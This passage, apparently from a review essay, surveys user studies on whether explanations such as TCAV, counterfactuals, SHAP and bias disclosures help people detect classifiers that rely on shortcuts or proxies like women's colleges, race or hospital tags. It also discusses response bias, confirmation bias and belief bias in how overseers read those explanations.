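However, the warning may have increased people's caution more than their ability to tell faulty models from sound ones. Among people who saw TCAV scores, it lowered the median for faulty models from 3 to 2 and for sound models from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response bias, though the medians are too coarse to rule out some gain in sensitivity as well.

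People may also recommend a model despite finding its fault. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may likewise have noticed the tag and decided it was acceptable. That would be a failure at the fourth step, but we can't tell from a rating whether the failure happened there or at the second step.

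TCAV is least useful to someone who has not been warned about a bias, because the user has to supply the concept to test. Software that finds concepts automatically could remove this obstacle. One such program, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

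An engineer who hasn't been warned about the tag could notice it in a counterfactual image. The colour result from Sixt and colleagues makes this plausible, but their participants had a list of attributes to consider. Neither experiment shows how many people would notice a shortcut in counterfactual images if nobody had suggested where to look.

### Searching with newer image generators

Image generators have improved a great deal since these experiments, and researchers now use them to look for biases that nobody planted. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) examines a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The researchers generated counterfactuals, which suggested that glasses raised the model's estimates. They then used an image editor to add glasses to portraits and ran the model again. Its estimates rose by about seven years on average, and the effect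 seemed stronger for men.

Using the counterfactuals to suggest a bias and a separate edit to test for it was sensible. But the people who inspected the images had built the method and knew how to read its output. We also can't tell from a single success how many other biases they missed.

Delzer and Bender give a rule for reading counterfactual images. The model may be using a valid strategy if the feature that ought to matter has changed, but it has probably learned a shortcut if only something irrelevant has changed. In their example, the counterfactual makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the real feature alone. They print the original, the counterfactual and a map of the differences side by side, which should make a faint change easier to find. With Sixt and colleagues' animals, though, such a map would also have drawn attention to the harmless change in the background.

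*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives the human reader a narrower task: to look at an image next to its counterfactual and decide whether the classifier should learn from the new version or discard it. The researchers also included a "teacher" that decided at random, to check that any improvement came from good judgements and not just from extra training images. But for most of their experiments, they replaced the person with a second network trained on data without the shortcut. Unlike a person, such a network never gets tired or overlooks a watermark, so we can learn little about human readers from those experiments.

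Another way to help readers is to describe the bias in words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures which a classifier assigns strongly to one class. A language model captions 50 of these pictures, then writes a report on the biases they suggest. The pictures show what the classifier responds to in general. They are not counterfactuals, since none is an altered copy of another.

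The researchers tried this on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one classifier on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. They recruited 100 people online for user studies, in which participants rated the bias reports from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The reports on the biased classifier averaged 4.2 and 4.1 for its two age groups, and those on a classifier trained on balanced data averaged 3.9 for both.

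These ratings are good, but Carnemolla and colleagues had told the participants about the biases in the data beforehand. Someone who already knows that men are over-represented can judge whether a report mentions it. The ratings don't show whether participants would have discovered the bias from the report, or whether they would have believed a fluent report about a bias that didn't exist. It would be easy to run a blind version of the study, in which participants read reports on biased and balanced classifiers without knowing which was which, and said what they thought each classifier relied on.

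People can also make the counterfactuals themselves. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people an interface for exploring a bird classifier. One version had six menus that each changed a part of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and the prediction and explanation updated to match. The explanations were mock-ups and participants weren't looking for a bias, so the study is only about how people use such a tool.

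Half of the participants found the editable version overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. The six menus allowed 64 different birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. To deal with this, participants in 61 of 72 trials changed one menu at a time and set it back before trying the next. Six participants used the edits to clear up something they had misunderstood in a static explanation.

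Changing one feature and watching the output tests whether the model relies on that feature, and these participants came up with this test without instructions. That is encouraging for overseers who have access to the model, even those with little training. But Panigrahi and colleagues chose which features participants could change, and all six menus were for parts of the bird, so participants could not have discovered if the classifier relied on the branch the bird was sitting on.

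## Experiments in which people judge decision models that use proxies

Sixt and colleagues' participants only had to notice which features a model used, whereas a loan officer must also recognise that attending a women's college is a proxy for gender. To test how much this extra step matters, Goyal and colleagues gave some people a loan model that used gender directly and others a model that used the applicant's college instead.

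### Gender on the form, or only the college

The loan profiles came from the micro-lending website Prosper. Each one listed the amount and purpose of the loan and the applicant's occupation, employment status and state. The data didn't include gender, because American law doesn't let lenders consider it, so the researchers assigned genders such that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had repaid on time. They then assigned each applicant a college, giving the women's colleges a realistic share of female graduates. All were liberal arts colleges with similar national rankings, so that reputation would not distort the results. The models were logistic regressions, which add up a weighted score for each input.

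The analysis covered 350 people recruited online. Each reviewed ten applicants with the model's predictions, and later ten more. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. A lender who followed these predictions would accept women at two-thirds the rate of men, a demographic parity of 0.67. The profiles showed either gender or college, but not both. For 206 participants, the profiles also included a bar chart of feature attributions, which showed how far each item had pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment.

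The researchers didn't mention fairness until everyone had finished the first ten applicants. They then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders, and to tick their reasons for disagreeing with the system from a list that included unfairness.

Everyone then received a disclosure that the model had failed the "80% rule", a guideline in American anti-discrimination law that treats one group's acceptance rate falling below four-fifths of another's as evidence of adverse impact. About half of the people who had seen colleges also got a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The other half learned only that models can discriminate through features that look neutral, with zip codes and race as the example. Everyone then reviewed the second ten applicants and answered the same questions again.

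The table shows how each measure changed. A drop in the fairness rating means people thought the model was less fair, and bold figures are statistically significant.

| Comparison | Profile showed | Fairness rating | Gave unfairness as a reason | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding charts, before any disclosure | Gender | **−0.89** | **+33 points** | **−0.13** |
| | College | +0.11 | −3 points | **−0.10** |
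| Disclosing the bias, no charts | Gender | −0.29 | +10 points | +0.09 |
| | College | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the college's link to gender, no charts | College | **−0.42** | **+16 points** | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with charts | Gender | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 |
| | College | **−0.43** | +3 points | **+0.10** |
| Disclosing the bias and the link, with charts | College | **−0.66** | **+22 points** | **+0.16** |
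| Charts and bias disclosure, against neither | Gender | **−1.01** | **+47 points** | +0.01 |
| | College | **−0.27** | −4 points | −0.03 |
| Charts and both disclosures, against neither | College | **−0.46** | **+15 points** | +0.03 |

### What the charts did on their own

The charts helped participants detect the bias when the model relied on gender, but had no measurable effect when it relied on the college. The charts gave the college its own bar, and some participants clearly noticed it, because they wrote about it when the researchers asked for their reasons. Participants failed at the third step, recognising the college as a proxy.

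Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. Without charts, they judged the colleges from their own knowledge, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, one participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another wrote that a co-educational college was "listed as a good one". The colleges had similar rankings, so these participants had probably judged the colleges' quality from the bars in the charts. They treated the model's penalty as information about the college, much as Tešić and Hahn's participants came to treat a salary model's inputs as causes of a higher salary.

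The charts also made decisions less equal, whether or not people had recognised the bias. Participants who saw them accepted fewer of the five women in each set, by 13 percentage points when the profile showed gender and by 7 when it showed the college. The acceptance rate for men did not change significantly in either case.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. A simpler mechanism might explain at least part of the effect. If people tend to accept more women than the model does, anything that makes them follow the model more closely will lower that number, even if they never look at the bar for the college. The written reasons show that some people did adopt the model's weighting of particular colleges, but not how many.

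In every condition, people made more equal decisions than the model would have made alone, but adding a chart reduced this benefit.

A lender that tested explanations only for accuracy might approve these charts and miss the harm, because the charts made decisions more accurate, by about 4 points with gender and 2 with the college. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, and they estimated each applicant's chance of repaying partly from the invented gender or college. Following the biased model therefore brought people closer to the answer scored as correct.

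Other ratings would have been just as misleading. People who saw charts with the college model rated its outputs 0.69 points more predictable on a five-point scale, but they were no better at recognising its bias. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI in general also tended to rate the college model as fairer. Goyal and colleagues found no such pattern when the model used gender openly, perhaps because even trusting people could see that bias.

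### What disclosure added

The researchers told people without charts that the model had failed the 80% rule, meaning that it treated men and women unequally. Surprisingly, their fairness ratings fell only slightly, and the drop was not significant. People who also learned which colleges were linked to women rated the model as significantly less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal.

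Disclosure worked better when participants also saw the charts. With the college model, telling people about both the bias and the link lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised parity by 0.16. The share of women accepted rose by 10 percentage points, while the share of men stayed about the same. Participants understood what the college bar in the chart meant, and several wrote that the model penalized women's colleges without justification.

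The charts had lowered parity in the first place, and disclosure roughly restored it. People who had both charts and full disclosure recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly more equal (last row of the table). Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend combining explanations with both disclosures to help people recognise a proxy, but not to make decisions fairer.

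Full disclosure without charts had a small positive estimated effect on parity, at 0.06. The groups without charts were smaller, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Everyone also received a disclosure before the second set of applicants, so the study can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of practice or of answering questions about gender and fairness. And because every participant worked with a biased model, the results can't show whether disclosure improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious.

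Disclosure also requires someone to have found the bias already. An organisation that knows its model penalises women's colleges could retrain it without the college feature, or stop using it. Goyal and colleagues point out that these options are not always available, for example when a company can only query another firm's model, and that technical fixes can be superficial. Disclosure may then be the best remedy. But the chart linking colleges to gender came from data that recorded both, and a lender who doesn't collect gender would have to establish the link from another source. This is easy for a women's college and much harder for an occupation or a zip code.

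### From recognising a bias to correcting it

Recognising that a model is biased doesn't tell an overseer which of its outputs to change. After full disclosure, many of Goyal and colleagues' participants acknowledged the bias but still agreed with the model's prediction or chose the neutral answer. The researchers counted neutral answers as agreement, so a participant who withheld judgement on a woman the model had refused was recorded as refusing her too. This scoring rule may explain part of the gap between recognising bias and correcting it.

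Some participants couldn't remember which colleges were for women. A label on each profile would have solved that. Others still trusted the model, including one who reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another, who knew about the bias, agreed with the decision to refuse a woman because she had more negatives than positives. Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

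That participant had all the information needed to correct the decision. When a model adds up its inputs, an overseer can ignore the bar for the suspect feature and check whether the remaining bars still add up to a refusal. A counterfactual that changed only the college would show her the result without the arithmetic. Counterfactuals could therefore be more useful than attributions for correcting individual decisions, once someone knows which feature to distrust. Goyal and colleagues tested only attributions, so their experiment can't confirm this.

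*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) measured people's suspicion of a model separately from their ability to spot its mistakes. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same recommendations, whose errors followed gender stereotypes. One group saw explanations highlighting words from a model that relied on gendered vocabulary, a second saw explanations highlighting words from a model that relied on job-related vocabulary, and a third saw no explanations.

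Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw gendered words thought the model less fair and overrode it more often. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that they overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than the group that saw job-related words, and that the extra overrides were no more accurate. Participants classified more women as professors, whether or not they were. This narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women only by shifting errors to different people.

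In signal detection terms, highlighting gendered words changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity to wrong recommendations. Their suspicion was still justified, because the model did rely on those words. An auditor deciding whether to approve the model needs to know about that reliance, but doesn't have to work out which teachers it has misclassified. A recruiter who uses the model on one candidate at a time needs to know whether it has misclassified that candidate, and the highlighting doesn't help with that.

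The job-related words had the opposite effect. People who saw them followed the stereotyped recommendations more closely, and the difference in error rates between men and women grew. The recommendations they saw were just as skewed as everyone else's, but nothing on their screens looked suspicious. An overseer who checks explanations only for gendered words would therefore approve a model that still makes these unequal errors. Job-related words may also correlate with gender in ways that few readers would notice.

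Gendered words are also proxies, in a sense, since they help to predict an occupation only through their connection with gender. But that connection is obvious to any reader, which puts the words somewhere between the "gender" and "college" bars in the loan experiment. People reacted to them much as they did to gender. Overseers can evidently object to a proxy when its link to the protected attribute is plain, but the women's colleges show that they are much less able to do so when it isn't.

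In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin used bidding in rental housing markets to study how a model's bias and explanations influence people's decisions. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of the study, explanations led participants to decide less fairly even after they could no longer see the model's predictions or explanations.

If that happens in practice, withdrawing a faulty model would not fully undo its effects. A loan officer who had learned from a chart that Bryn Mawr graduates were poor risks might go on refusing them. This carry-over would also complicate audits in which the same person first works with the model and later judges applicants alone, because her later judgements would not be independent of the model.

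### Counterfactuals that name race

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested counterfactual explanations, which they called "sensitivity-based". They trained a logistic regression on records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. The model received each defendant's race, age, type of charge, previous convictions and juvenile record. ProPublica had reported racial bias in COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in that county.

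For each defendant, the software changed one feature at a time and reported every change that reversed the prediction. In one explanation, participants read that the model would not have predicted that a man named Nolan would reoffend if he had been white. Because the software tested each feature separately, it reported race whenever changing it reversed the prediction, even if a smaller change to another feature would have done the same. In the computed loan example, the explanation omitted the college because a smaller change in income was enough to reverse the prediction.

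The researchers randomly assigned 160 people to one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Sensitivity:** the single changes that would have reversed this prediction.
- **Influence:** the weight of every feature in the model, shown as rows of plus and minus signs. It was the same for all defendants.
- **Demographic:** how often people in each category of the training data had reoffended.
- **Case-based:** how often defendants with identical or very similar records had reoffended.

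Half of the participants judged a model trained on the original data, and the other half judged a model trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. The processing changed the weight of race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each participant considered six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the software had made each prediction. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race reversed the original model's prediction.

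People rated the original model as less fair than the processed one, and they rated predictions as less fair for defendants whose race affected the prediction. This second difference was significantly larger with sensitivity explanations than with the list of weights. That comparison is a little unequal, however, because the list is the same for every defendant and so gives people no reason to rate one differently from another. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much any of the four types of explanation improved on having none.

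Sensitivity explanations seemed especially good at exposing the original model's use of race, but this result was significant only when the researchers took into account participants' opinions on using race. About a third of participants considered it fair to use race in predicting crime or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Reading that a defendant's race had changed the prediction lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already objected to using race.

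So a counterfactual can help people notice a feature and connect it to a particular decision, and this probably holds for proxies too. People's ability to then recognise the feature as unfair probably doesn't carry over, because Dodge and colleagues' explanations used the word "Caucasian", so nobody had to work out what the feature stood for. If the model had used a zip code, the explanation would have given another five-digit number. A third of the participants didn't object even to race itself, and far more people might think it reasonable to consider a college or a neighbourhood.

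Counterfactual explanations will also rarely mention a weak feature. In the original model, changing race reversed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants, all close to the borderline. The researchers deliberately showed such cases in two of the six trials. A judge who read one explanation per defendant in ordinary cases would see race mentioned about once in every 44, and might well take it for an oddity. A list of the model's weights would show race every time. Someone using counterfactuals to check the whole model would do better to search for borderline cases first, or to count how often changing race reversed the prediction.

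### Explanations that leave the feature out

An accurate explanation can also omit the features that matter. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested the effect of adding information that is true but useless for judging a model's fairness. They used records of about 20,000 law graduates who had taken the American bar exam, and a model whose only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

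The rule was right 93.7 per cent of the time, whereas predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time. Participants did not see this comparison.

The analysis included 83 people, each of whom reviewed eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. All participants saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. Of these participants, 28 saw nothing else, 27 also saw accuracy statistics, and 28 saw those statistics along with charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. These similar candidates' profiles showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped to hide that the model would have failed every Black man.

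| | Profile and prediction | Plus accuracy statistics | Plus charts and similar candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% (both groups together) | | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% (both groups together) | | 89.3% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Rated the model fair across races (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything were also significantly more satisfied with the explanation. Ratings of fairness across genders, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups, although they tended in the same direction.

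In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender in their written answers. Fewer did so in each of the other groups. No participant identified the rule, and only three showed even a partial understanding of what drove the predictions. Two of those three named race and family income.

The model in this experiment used the protected attributes race and gender directly, rather than proxies for them. Both were labeled on the profile, and a careful reader could have noticed that the model failed only Black men. If people overlook race and gender in such a simple model, they are unlikely to do better with a feature whose connection to race they would have to work out. The charts of grades and test scores also encouraged people to look elsewhere by suggesting that the model used those features.

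Correll and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have exposed the rule, such as feature importance scores. Their results therefore show what happens when an explanation doesn't name the right feature, and they aren't evidence against explanations that do. A counterfactual explanation would have had to name race or gender, because no other information affects the prediction and only changing one of them could turn a predicted failure into a pass. The exception would be software that refuses to change such features because candidates can't act on them. It would find no counterfactual for any Black man, and an attentive overseer might learn something about the rule from that.

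The experiment also didn't include a sound model, and the extra charts would presumably have made people agree more with a sound model too. Such a change in response bias is dangerous for oversight because it makes people less inclined to question a model without helping them judge it.

### Displays that state the bias

Instead of hoping that people will infer a bias from an explanation, designers can show the bias itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, did this with parole decisions and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Their 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to offenders whose profiles the researchers had balanced by race, sex and later reoffending. Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order:

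1. They made 8 decisions alone.
2. They made 16 decisions with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole.
3. They made 32 decisions with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. A vertical line marked how strongly the AI favoured one group, and bars showed how much each feature contributed to that bias.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole, and did the same for men and women. Both differences were significantly smaller with the bias charts than when people decided alone. Differences in overall accuracy between groups also shrank, while accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout.

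The number of decisions may explain much of this. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates can easily deny parole to three of one group and one of the other by chance, which gives a difference of 50 percentage points. With 16 candidates in each group, such a large difference is very unlikely. If a person with no bias decided every case by tossing a coin, the expected absolute difference with *n* candidates in each group would be

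(2*n*)! / (*n*!² × 4ⁿ)

The table compares this with the differences in denial rates that Daish and colleagues found, in percentage points.

| | Alone (*n* = 4) | With AI advice (*n* = 8) | With advice and bias chart (*n* = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Between men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Expected from coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

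The coin tosses come very close to the results for race. Daish and colleagues knew about the problem and ran a simulation beforehand, in which the extra variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. Still, the coin-toss calculation suggests that people could have produced most of the reported improvement without becoming any fairer. Comparing the same number of decisions from each condition would be a more convincing test.

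Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't show whether explanations help people detect that a model relies on proxies. The charts showed the direction and size of the bias and labelled race explicitly, so participants didn't have to discover the bias or recognise a proxy. There was also no biased model to detect, because the researchers balanced the recommendations across groups and generated the values on the charts at random. A chart could therefore show a strong bias against Black candidates next to advice that had none, and people who adjusted their decisions to counter it would have been responding only to the chart.

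Participants still correctly identified the amount of bias shown on the chart only 65 per cent of the time, and the group it disadvantaged only 60 per cent of the time. They found the system significantly harder to use with the charts than without them, and they followed the AI's advice about equally often with or without them.

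## How prior beliefs change what people see in an explanation

In the loan experiment, people who trusted AI in general tended to give higher fairness ratings to the model that used colleges. They were wrong about that model, but letting an earlier belief affect how one reads an explanation isn't always a mistake. An overseer with good reason to think a model is sound should need more evidence before rejecting it.

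### Using a prior and distorting the evidence

Suppose an explanation shows the suspect feature 60 per cent of the time if the model relies on it, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, an overseer who sees the feature should triple her odds that the model relies on it, because the feature is three times as likely to appear if it does. If she started at 5 per cent, her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14 per cent. A colleague who started at 50 per cent should move to 75 per cent. They still disagree after reading the same explanation, though neither has made an error.

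Overseers with different prior beliefs should disagree less as they read more explanations. Explanations show the proxy feature 60 per cent of the time when the model is faulty and 20 per cent when it is sound, so an overseer should triple the odds that the model is faulty when the feature appears and halve them when it doesn't. Ten independent explanations of a faulty model will typically show the feature six times and omit it four times, which multiplies the odds by 3⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 46.

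An overseer might be so convinced the model is sound that she partly dismisses the proxy feature whenever an explanation shows it. She multiplies her odds that the model relies on the feature by 1.5 when she should multiply them by 3, but she gives full weight to explanations that omit the feature.

| Overseer | Belief at the start | After one explanation that shows the feature | After ten typical explanations of a faulty model |
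|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the evidence correctly | 5% | 14% | 71% |
| Reads the evidence correctly | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Half dismisses the feature | 5% | 7% | 4% |

After ten explanations, the third overseer is slightly more confident in the faulty model than at the start. Further explanations of the same kind would make her even more confident.

People can also distort evidence by searching only where they expect to find a fault. An auditor who is sure that a model relies on zip codes might collect explanations that mention them and stop when she has ten. If one in five explanations mentions zip codes even when the model doesn't rely on them, she would find ten after reading about 50. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs.

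### Models that behave as people expect

A related error is belief bias, the tendency to judge an explanation or argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the same argument about cats, whose conclusion is true. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue that this bias affects many experiments on explanations, and they test what happens when a model's behaviour doesn't fit people's expectations.

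The researchers used models that answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by picking out words from the passage. One model did this well. They trained another to find the last word of the question and return the first place where it occurs in the passage, whatever the question meant. They also ran both models on passages with an added sentence that tends to mislead software but not people.

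The 123 participants predicted each model's answer. Some saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores highlighted, with scores calculated using either plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and others saw no highlighting. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each prediction, so they could learn from experience. The table shows how often their predictions matched the model's answer.

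| Model and passages | No highlighting | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Last-word model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

With the last-word model, plain gradients did better than Integrated Gradients by 9 to 11 points, but a researcher who tested only the good model would conclude that Integrated Gradients was the better method. People who saw no highlighting didn't work out the last-word rule even after many examples. On ordinary passages, they gave the correct answer to the question 48 per cent of the time and the model's answer only 16 per cent of the time.

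A model that fits people's expectations can look well understood because people can predict it without understanding it. The good model answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the correct answer would therefore have been right about that model about 75 per cent of the time, but right about the last-word model only about 15 per cent of the time. A model that relies on a proxy is closer to the good model in this respect. The hospital tag predicts arthritis in most of the images an engineer is likely to see, so she could predict the model's diagnoses well just from knowing about knees. She would be wrong only on images where the tag points to the wrong diagnosis.

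The improvement from highlighting doesn't all reflect better understanding. Participants could see the highlighted words while they made predictions, so they may have just picked an answer from among them. Without highlighting, they found the correct answer less than half the time even when the model was good, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully. González and colleagues left out each person's first 15 examples because people needed that long to learn from the highlighting.

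In a second experiment, 48 other people saw highlighting for two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When the choice was between the good model and the last-word model, they were right 95 per cent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89 per cent with plain gradients, a difference that wasn't significant. The researchers then replaced the last-word model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the good model on the usual measure but whose mistakes were more ordinary. People were still right 85 per cent of the time with plain gradients, but only 52 per cent with Integrated Gradients, no better than guessing.

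When participants were asked how the worse model would fail, half of the responses in the Integrated Gradients group were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15 per cent in the other group. But González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients was more faithful to the models. If it was, these participants found the more accurate explanation less useful because it didn't match how they thought reasoning should look. In that case, an organisation that chose its explanation software by user testing could end up with the less faithful method.

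### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used 19 studies with 50 people each to test how often people believe a wrong prediction when it comes with an explanation. In some studies, participants saw one photograph at a time with an explanation of the model's prediction, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so that people had to rely on the explanation.

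Two of the methods, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photograph to similar parts of training images, so they are closer to example-based explanations. The table shows the share of predictions that participants believed.

| Images | Method | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
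| Birds | GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds | BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds | ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Everyday objects | GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| Everyday objects | BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

In every row, people believed more than half of the incorrect predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. That may be the wrong name for it, since most participants knew little about bird species and had no view of their own to confirm. They may have assumed that software is usually right, or tended to agree with whatever was on the screen. The study also can't show that explanations made people more credulous, because it had no comparison group without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. The last column is more informative because it largely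 removes the effect of response bias. The difference was small for three of the six combinations.

The researchers designed another task to get around people's tendency to agree. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and had to pick the correct one, even if they found all four convincing. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. For birds that the model had classified correctly, people were right 71.2 per cent of the time with GradCAM, 54.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, 45.6 per cent with BagNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell to 26.4 per cent with GradCAM and 32.0 per cent with BagNet.

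GradCAM did poorly when people judged single predictions of birds, but it did best when they compared four, a display that comes close to a contrastive explanation. It helped much less when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help. These tasks also test only whether people can tell that a prediction is wrong. A model that diagnoses arthritis from a hospital tag is usually right, so someone who believed its diagnoses would score well without noticing the tag.

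### Less attention to welcome answers

People may also overlook a proxy because they don't read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most also saw a feature attribution, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people.

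When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they took 54 per cent as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. This doesn't by itself show that they skipped the explanation, because the group without explanations showed a similar pattern, and confirming a choice is faster than reconsidering it.

The second round of the study gives better evidence because it included a hidden test. The researchers placed an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. The AI had agreed with each person's first choice. They did about as well on the prediction task as people in an earlier laboratory study, so they probably weren't just clicking through. They seem to have seen no reason to read an explanation of something they already believed. But the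 researchers didn't run a matching test where the AI disagreed, so we can't tell how much of this inattention was due to the agreement. They also planned the study for other purposes and call their analysis exploratory.

Skipping the explanations for outputs they already agree with is sensible for people who only have to decide about one student, because those explanations are unlikely to change the decision, but it is a serious problem for people looking for proxies. A proxy by definition goes with the right answer much of the time, so many of the explanations that could reveal it accompany outputs that people already agree with. For example, a loan officer who would have refused an applicant because of her income has little reason to study the bar showing how much her college affected the model's output.

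### Counsellors who disagreed with a feature

Most of these participants knew little about the subject and had little at stake. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied counsellors at work in a public employment service in the European Union. The counsellors had to assess each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, a machine-learning model gave them a risk score and an assessment of low, medium or high, which they could keep or replace.

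The researchers randomly assigned three job centres, with 79 counsellors, to receive explanations. Counsellors at another three centres, 77 in all, saw only the score and the assessment. The explanations, generated with SHAP, listed six features. For a high-risk assessment, these were the six that had raised the risk most. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

To find where counsellors and the model disagreed, the researchers used only the centres without explanations. They estimated which features went with a high-risk prediction and which went with counsellors changing the prediction. One notable disagreement was over college education, which the model tended to treat as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower the predicted risk for people who had been to college.

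The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had assessed as high risk. When college was not among the six features shown, counsellors with explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When college was among them, the gap was 10.4 points wider. The researchers knew which cases in the comparison group would have displayed college, so they could compare the same kinds of cases with and without explanations. Most of the additional loss came from cases in which counsellors changed the model's assessment.

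Wan and colleagues attribute this to salience. A short list of features makes the disagreement stand out, so the counsellor focuses on college and neglects features she would otherwise have considered. Dealing with the conflict also takes mental effort. But nobody measured what the counsellors looked at, and other explanations are possible.

Differences between the job centres may explain the result. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the three centres with explanations had the three worst results, there would be a one in 20 chance of that happening by luck. The reported significance levels are much stronger than that, but the regression adjusts only for the risk score and the time of year, not for the centre. A general difference in skill between centres can't explain the result, because the additional 10.4 points come from comparing college cases with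 other cases in the same centres. Local differences in how easily graduates found work could explain it, and they are a real possibility because the year after registration fell largely within the pandemic.

**The counsellors may simply have rejected the model more often.** A counsellor who reads that college raises the risk may think this is absurd and replace a correct prediction, without neglecting any other feature. Counting how often each group changed the assessment in college cases would help to test this. The confidence results count slightly against it. Among counsellors who changed the assessment, those who saw college in the explanation were less confident in their final decision, but people who had dismissed the model as absurd should have been more confident.

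The counsellors may not have held the belief. The researchers inferred it from the comparison group's overall behaviour and did not ask individual counsellors about it. Counsellors may have changed their assessments for people with degrees because they knew something else about those people, such as a job offer.

The evidence that decisions got worse when explanations displayed college is thus stronger than the evidence for why. The SHAP explanations list six features, while a counterfactual explanation might name only one, for example by stating that the model would have predicted a lower risk if the person had not gone to college. If decisions got worse because the explanations made college salient, a counterfactual like this could do more harm, but nobody has tested this.

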